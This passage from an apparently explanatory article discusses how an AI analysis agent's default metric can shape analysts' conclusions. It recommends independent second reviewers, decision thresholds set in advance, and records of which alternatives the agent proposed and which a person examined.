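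Their agreement would mostly reflect the shared default. A second person who works from the original problem gives the firm a real check, although two people with the same training may share a habit. The Anthropic study did not test this step, and the step takes somebody's time, so it makes most sense where the choice of metric could reverse the decision.

It may also help to set the rule for the final decision in advance, as the cooperative's board did with its threshold. The agent's direct influence was smallest on the final recommendation, where that rule applied. But the researchers did not compare groups with and without a threshold, and the agent could still affect the estimate that the analysts compared with the threshold. The firm would need to decide how to measure savings as well as how much saving is enough.

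KIberblick recommends recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which the person examined. A manager who signs off the work can then see whether anybody considered another metric. The manager should also decide beforehand which choices need a person's own judgement and allow time for them. An analyst with an hour to deliver a whole model will probably accept the tool's metric, whatever the sign-off form requires.
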